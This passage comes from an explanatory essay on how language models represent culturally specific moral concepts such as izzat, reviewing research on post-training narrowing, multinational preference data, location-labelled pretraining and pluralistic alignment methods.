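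Models do respond to such clues. In the study by Durmus and colleagues, naming Russia completely changed a model's answer about sex outside marriage. *One Model, Many Morals* reports that models' judgments also shift with the moral values a scenario's wording emphasises. But the shifts differed between languages, and the judgments did not simply reproduce the values of each language's speakers. That paper combined equality and proportionality into a single fairness score, so it can't show whether context changed which of the two a model applied.

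Context is least likely to help the people whose concepts are rare in the training text. If a user in Lahore writes in English and doesn't mention where she lives, the model has no clue which sense of "fair" she means. If she does mention it, that helps only if the model has learned which sense goes with Lahore. A sense it never learned will have a probability near zero in any context. Researchers could test this by asking a model to divide a dead farmer's land fairly among his children, changing only the country and who had worked the land, and checking the answers with local people.

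### How post-training affects the range of views

Post-training can make a model less responsive to context and its answers less varied. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models from several families with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from international surveys. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. Every post-trained version was farther than its base model from all three countries. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States. This is probably largely because the post-trained models put most of their probability on a few options, which increases their measured distance from any population whose answers are divided.

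Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared the answers of nine models based on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with those of people in seven countries on 245 survey questions. After post-training, the models agreed more with Americans relative to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. For example, base Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Agreement with Germans, Australians and Brazilians barely changed relative to Americans. So post-training can move a model's answers away from everyone's, but further from some populations' than from others'. These models are now old, and the study measured their answers rather than their internal representations.

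Ryan and colleagues also examined Starling, a reward model used to score a language model's answers during post-training. Starling ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 poll (a correlation of 0.93). But the language model trained with it did not adopt this ranking and still rated countries much as its base model did. Post-training seems to have had little effect on questions unlike the ones it covered.

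Later studies examined which stage of post-training changes a model's views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 550 contested questions adapted from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of people's conversations with models and ratings of the answers. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned the smallest Llama on real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they fine-tuned the same model on artificial task instructions, neutral answers hardly increased, but support for immigration rose by 15 points.

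The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed their positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a standard pair usually express nearly the same values. When they trained models on pairs with contrasting values, this stage could change the models' positions too.

The breadth of the fine-tuning examples also affects how varied a model's answers are. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, generated 16 answers to each prompt with 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models was fine-tuned on 2.3 million reasoning examples written by just two other models. On PRISM's prompts, it lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Across 15 tasks, fine-tuning on these examples removed 62% of diversity on average. When the developers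 then fine-tuned that model on examples from more sources, it regained a median of 40% of what it had lost. Answers that vary less in meaning don't necessarily express fewer moral views. The narrowed model's answers to PRISM's prompts still often contradicted each other, though the researchers couldn't tell whether they reflected a range of views or were just inconsistent.

A model with a narrow default could still be useful to everyone if it changed its answer on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether it would. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, each matching one end of a cultural dimension such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end at a time, then gave each model three tasks:

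- **Default.** Choose an action, with no perspective specified.
- **Steering.** Choose the action that fits a stated principle, even if it would normally recommend the other.
- **Recognition.** Identify which action expresses the stated principle.

The models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With further training, they became worse at following the opposite principle, and recognition declined at about the same rate. This happened even for dilemmas about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. When steering failed, the models usually failed at recognition too, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures.

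Dierking and colleagues then took Llama models whose steering and recognition scores had fallen almost to zero and trained them briefly on recognition questions alone. Both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. Some of the gain may be practice with the format, since the two tasks have similar wording, but brief training on multiple-choice questions is unlikely to have taught the models what collectivism is. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action could also still argue for it in their own words. The models probably still represented the concept but failed to use it in these tasks, though only measurements inside the models could confirm that.

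The experiment was deliberately extreme, since commercial developers don't train a model on only one side of a single value. It also used values that are well documented in English. A model that started with a weaker concept might lose it sooner and recover it less easily, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Preference data from several countries

If narrow examples and similar pairs cause much of the narrowing, developers could collect preferences from a wider range of people. PRISM was an early attempt, with 1,500 participants and samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but over 40% were from those two. Only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in a language other than English.

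More varied participants can't help if the answers they choose from are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If a model offers four secular answers, nobody can express a preference for a religious one.

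To measure how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all of their answers leaned secular and favoured self-expression over security. Together, the models' answers covered the preferences of only 41% of people. A set of four answers from the same model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

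To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write four answers that represent diverse values, instead of generating four answers independently. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then tried to train models towards each value, using either PRISM's original answers or the more varied ones. Models trained on the original answers beat untrained models about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. These figures may be too high because the same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, but it did so for both sets of answers.

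Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have already learned about different values but default to some of them. This is convincing for broad contrasts, such as religious and secular values, but less certain for izzat, because a model can't offer an answer based on a concept it hasn't learned. They used their method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see disagreement within a country.

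*PLURAL* starts from existing surveys instead. Agarwal and colleagues had language models turn the survey answers of 100 people in each of 20 countries into everyday dilemmas, with a response each person would probably prefer and one they would not. They then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. They tested the copies with GLOBE, a different framework that rates societies on nine dimensions such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Training reduced the error by 15.7% for Japan, the smallest reduction, and 27.7% for India, the largest. Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Even giving the model the country's actual GLOBE scores often didn't help.

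The five trained copies were still much more alike than the countries. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles, or 30% with supervised fine-tuning instead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a shift that all five copies shared, rather than from what is distinctive about India or Japan. When asked which answer was "more typical" of their country's values, people in India and Japan chose the trained model's over the original's about 71% of the time, while the result for Brazil was not clearly better than chance. But people could also choose an answer as more typical because it matched a stereotype.

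### Matching remedies to causes

The right remedy depends on why a model serves a population badly, a point that Khanuja and colleagues also make about cultural knowledge.

| Cause | Remedy that fits | Remedy unlikely to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the concept | Text by people who use it | Telling the model to adopt their perspective |
| The model learned it but doesn't apply it | Prompting, steering or retrieval | More text of the same kind |
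| The model applies it only on request | Feedback and examples with varied values | A larger sample of similar answers |

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) separated the first two causes in *MAPLE*. They noted that a model may know when the school year begins in many countries but answer "September" for all of them. They trained some models from scratch on English-language news with each article's web address, country and continent added to the top of the text, and otherwise identical models on the same articles without these labels.

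They tested the models on 1,700 questions that have different answers in two countries, such as which agency publishes census figures. A model passed if it favoured the right answer of the two in each country. When both models received the location in the prompt, the one trained with labels passed more often:

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
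| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels added less than three points, while the larger models did far better with or without them. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with labels also gained 5.1 points on NormAd, a test of etiquette, and 8.4 on GlobalOpinionQA. These two tests are more relevant to values than the census questions are, but neither measures how clearly a model encodes a moral concept.

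Web addresses alone provided most of the benefit. They could also help a model distinguish a Lahore newspaper's account of izzat from a London newspaper's, which counting the word can't do. But developers can't always tell where a document comes from, and Al Ghussin and colleagues could locate only about a quarter of the documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. A location label also identifies the publisher rather than the author, so a foreign correspondent's report and a local columnist's essay could have the same label.

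Mukherjee and colleagues then left out one continent's articles at a time. The resulting models were worse at predicting text from that continent, with or without labels. Labels can't make up for missing text, though they do help a model organise the articles it was trained on.

Even a little new text may help a lot, at least with language ability. Ryan and colleagues found that about 13% of the fine-tuning data for Tülu 2, a supposedly English model, was in other languages, and that the model's reading comprehension improved in all nine languages they tested. But only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and its accuracy on a separate Bengali question-answering test fell by about 8%. For a concept like izzat, the most useful additions would probably be accounts by people who live with it, including those who resent it. Retrieval, which gives the model a relevant passage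 along with the question, can partly fill a gap without retraining, but only if someone has written such a passage and the model can understand it.

For a skewed default, developers can change what post-training rewards. Standard methods reward preferred answers but penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Dierking and colleagues show how this magnifies small differences. If every answer from one perspective earns at least $\Delta$ more reward than every answer from another, training multiplies the odds between the perspectives by at least

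$$e^{\beta\Delta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model starts out evenly divided between telling the sister to wait and telling her to go ahead, and raters slightly prefer the second answer. If $\beta\Delta = 3$, the odds become about 20 to 1, and the advice to wait falls from 50% of answers to about 5%.

Their alternative lets the developer specify a target $q$ for how often each perspective $s$ should appear. The best compromise between the target and ordinary training is

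$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{ordinary}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

With an even target and $\alpha = 0.5$, the advice to wait would appear in about 18% of answers instead of 5%. In two preliminary tests, a practical version moved the model's answers on one value closer to the target while training increased the reward on another. In that version, a language model judges which perspective each answer expresses. If the judge can't tell izzat from reputation, the developer can't know whether the model meets a target for izzat.

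Other researchers train a model to present several views in a single answer. An earlier system combined a main model with others specialised in particular communities, plus one to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to write the whole answer. This takes less compute to run, but the model can only include views that it has learned or that its training rewards.

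### Whose norms should count

Making a model better at reflecting local norms can conflict with standards meant for everyone. Zhou and colleagues offer only weak evidence that less Western models break human rights standards more often, but they did find that some models agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is". Agarwal and colleagues deliberately kept their respondents' views intact, so their dataset includes arguments that bribery is acceptable or that men have a stronger right to jobs than women. Their trained models came no closer, on average, to the target countries' scores on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that earlier safety training may have hindered the change.

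One side of this dispute holds that a developer shouldn't help enforce a norm on people whom the norm harms, however popular it is. African, Arab and Southeast Asian charters also make it harder to dismiss human rights as purely Western. The other side replies that general principles leave most questions open, and that developers tend to settle those questions by their own customs. Each side is partly right. A right to leave a marriage rules out advising the parents to threaten the sister, but it doesn't determine whether she would be wise to wait two months. Even with a commitment to human rights, a model needs to understand izzat well, because it can't help the sister resist pressure it doesn't recognise.

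It is also unclear who should speak for a culture. GLOBE's scores come from middle managers, and the people who judged the *PLURAL* models were mostly young and male. The British South Asian women in the research on self-harm said the burden of izzat falls unequally. A model trained on a community's average view could present a father's opinion to his daughter as the view of her culture.

The same averages can become stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues accept that a model will stereotype people if it assumes every user holds their country's typical values, but will erase them if it ignores national differences. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend treating location as information about context, not as evidence of a person's identity or values. A model could use location to identify which pressures the sister may face, then ask how much weight she gives them.

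How clearly a model encodes a view is no measure of how much that view should count. Clear encoding may only mean that many people wrote about it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit by estimating how much each member of a representative "jury" would value an answer and combining their scores:

$$w = \left(\frac{j_1^{r} + j_2^{r} + \dots + j_n^{r}}{n}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $j_i$ is the score from juror $i$, and the power $r$, which is at most 1, sets how much the worst-off jurors count. Suppose four jurors give one answer scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all give another a 6. With $r = 1$, the formula gives the average score, so the first answer wins by 7 to 6. As $r$ falls far below zero, the result approaches the lowest score, so the second answer wins by 6 to 1. We can't determine which $r$ is right by measuring a model's internal activity. Some philosophers would reject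 the formula because they think that values such as family honour and personal freedom can't be traded off on one scale.

Better encoding also puts the privacy of the people it is meant to serve at risk. Ziems and colleagues point out that many people don't know their writing is in web corpora and never consented to its use. The most informative text about izzat would include family arguments, private advice and accounts of shame, which people have good reason to keep out of a company's training data. A community might agree to share such material only for certain uses, or it might refuse, in which case models will continue to learn about izzat mostly from outsiders.
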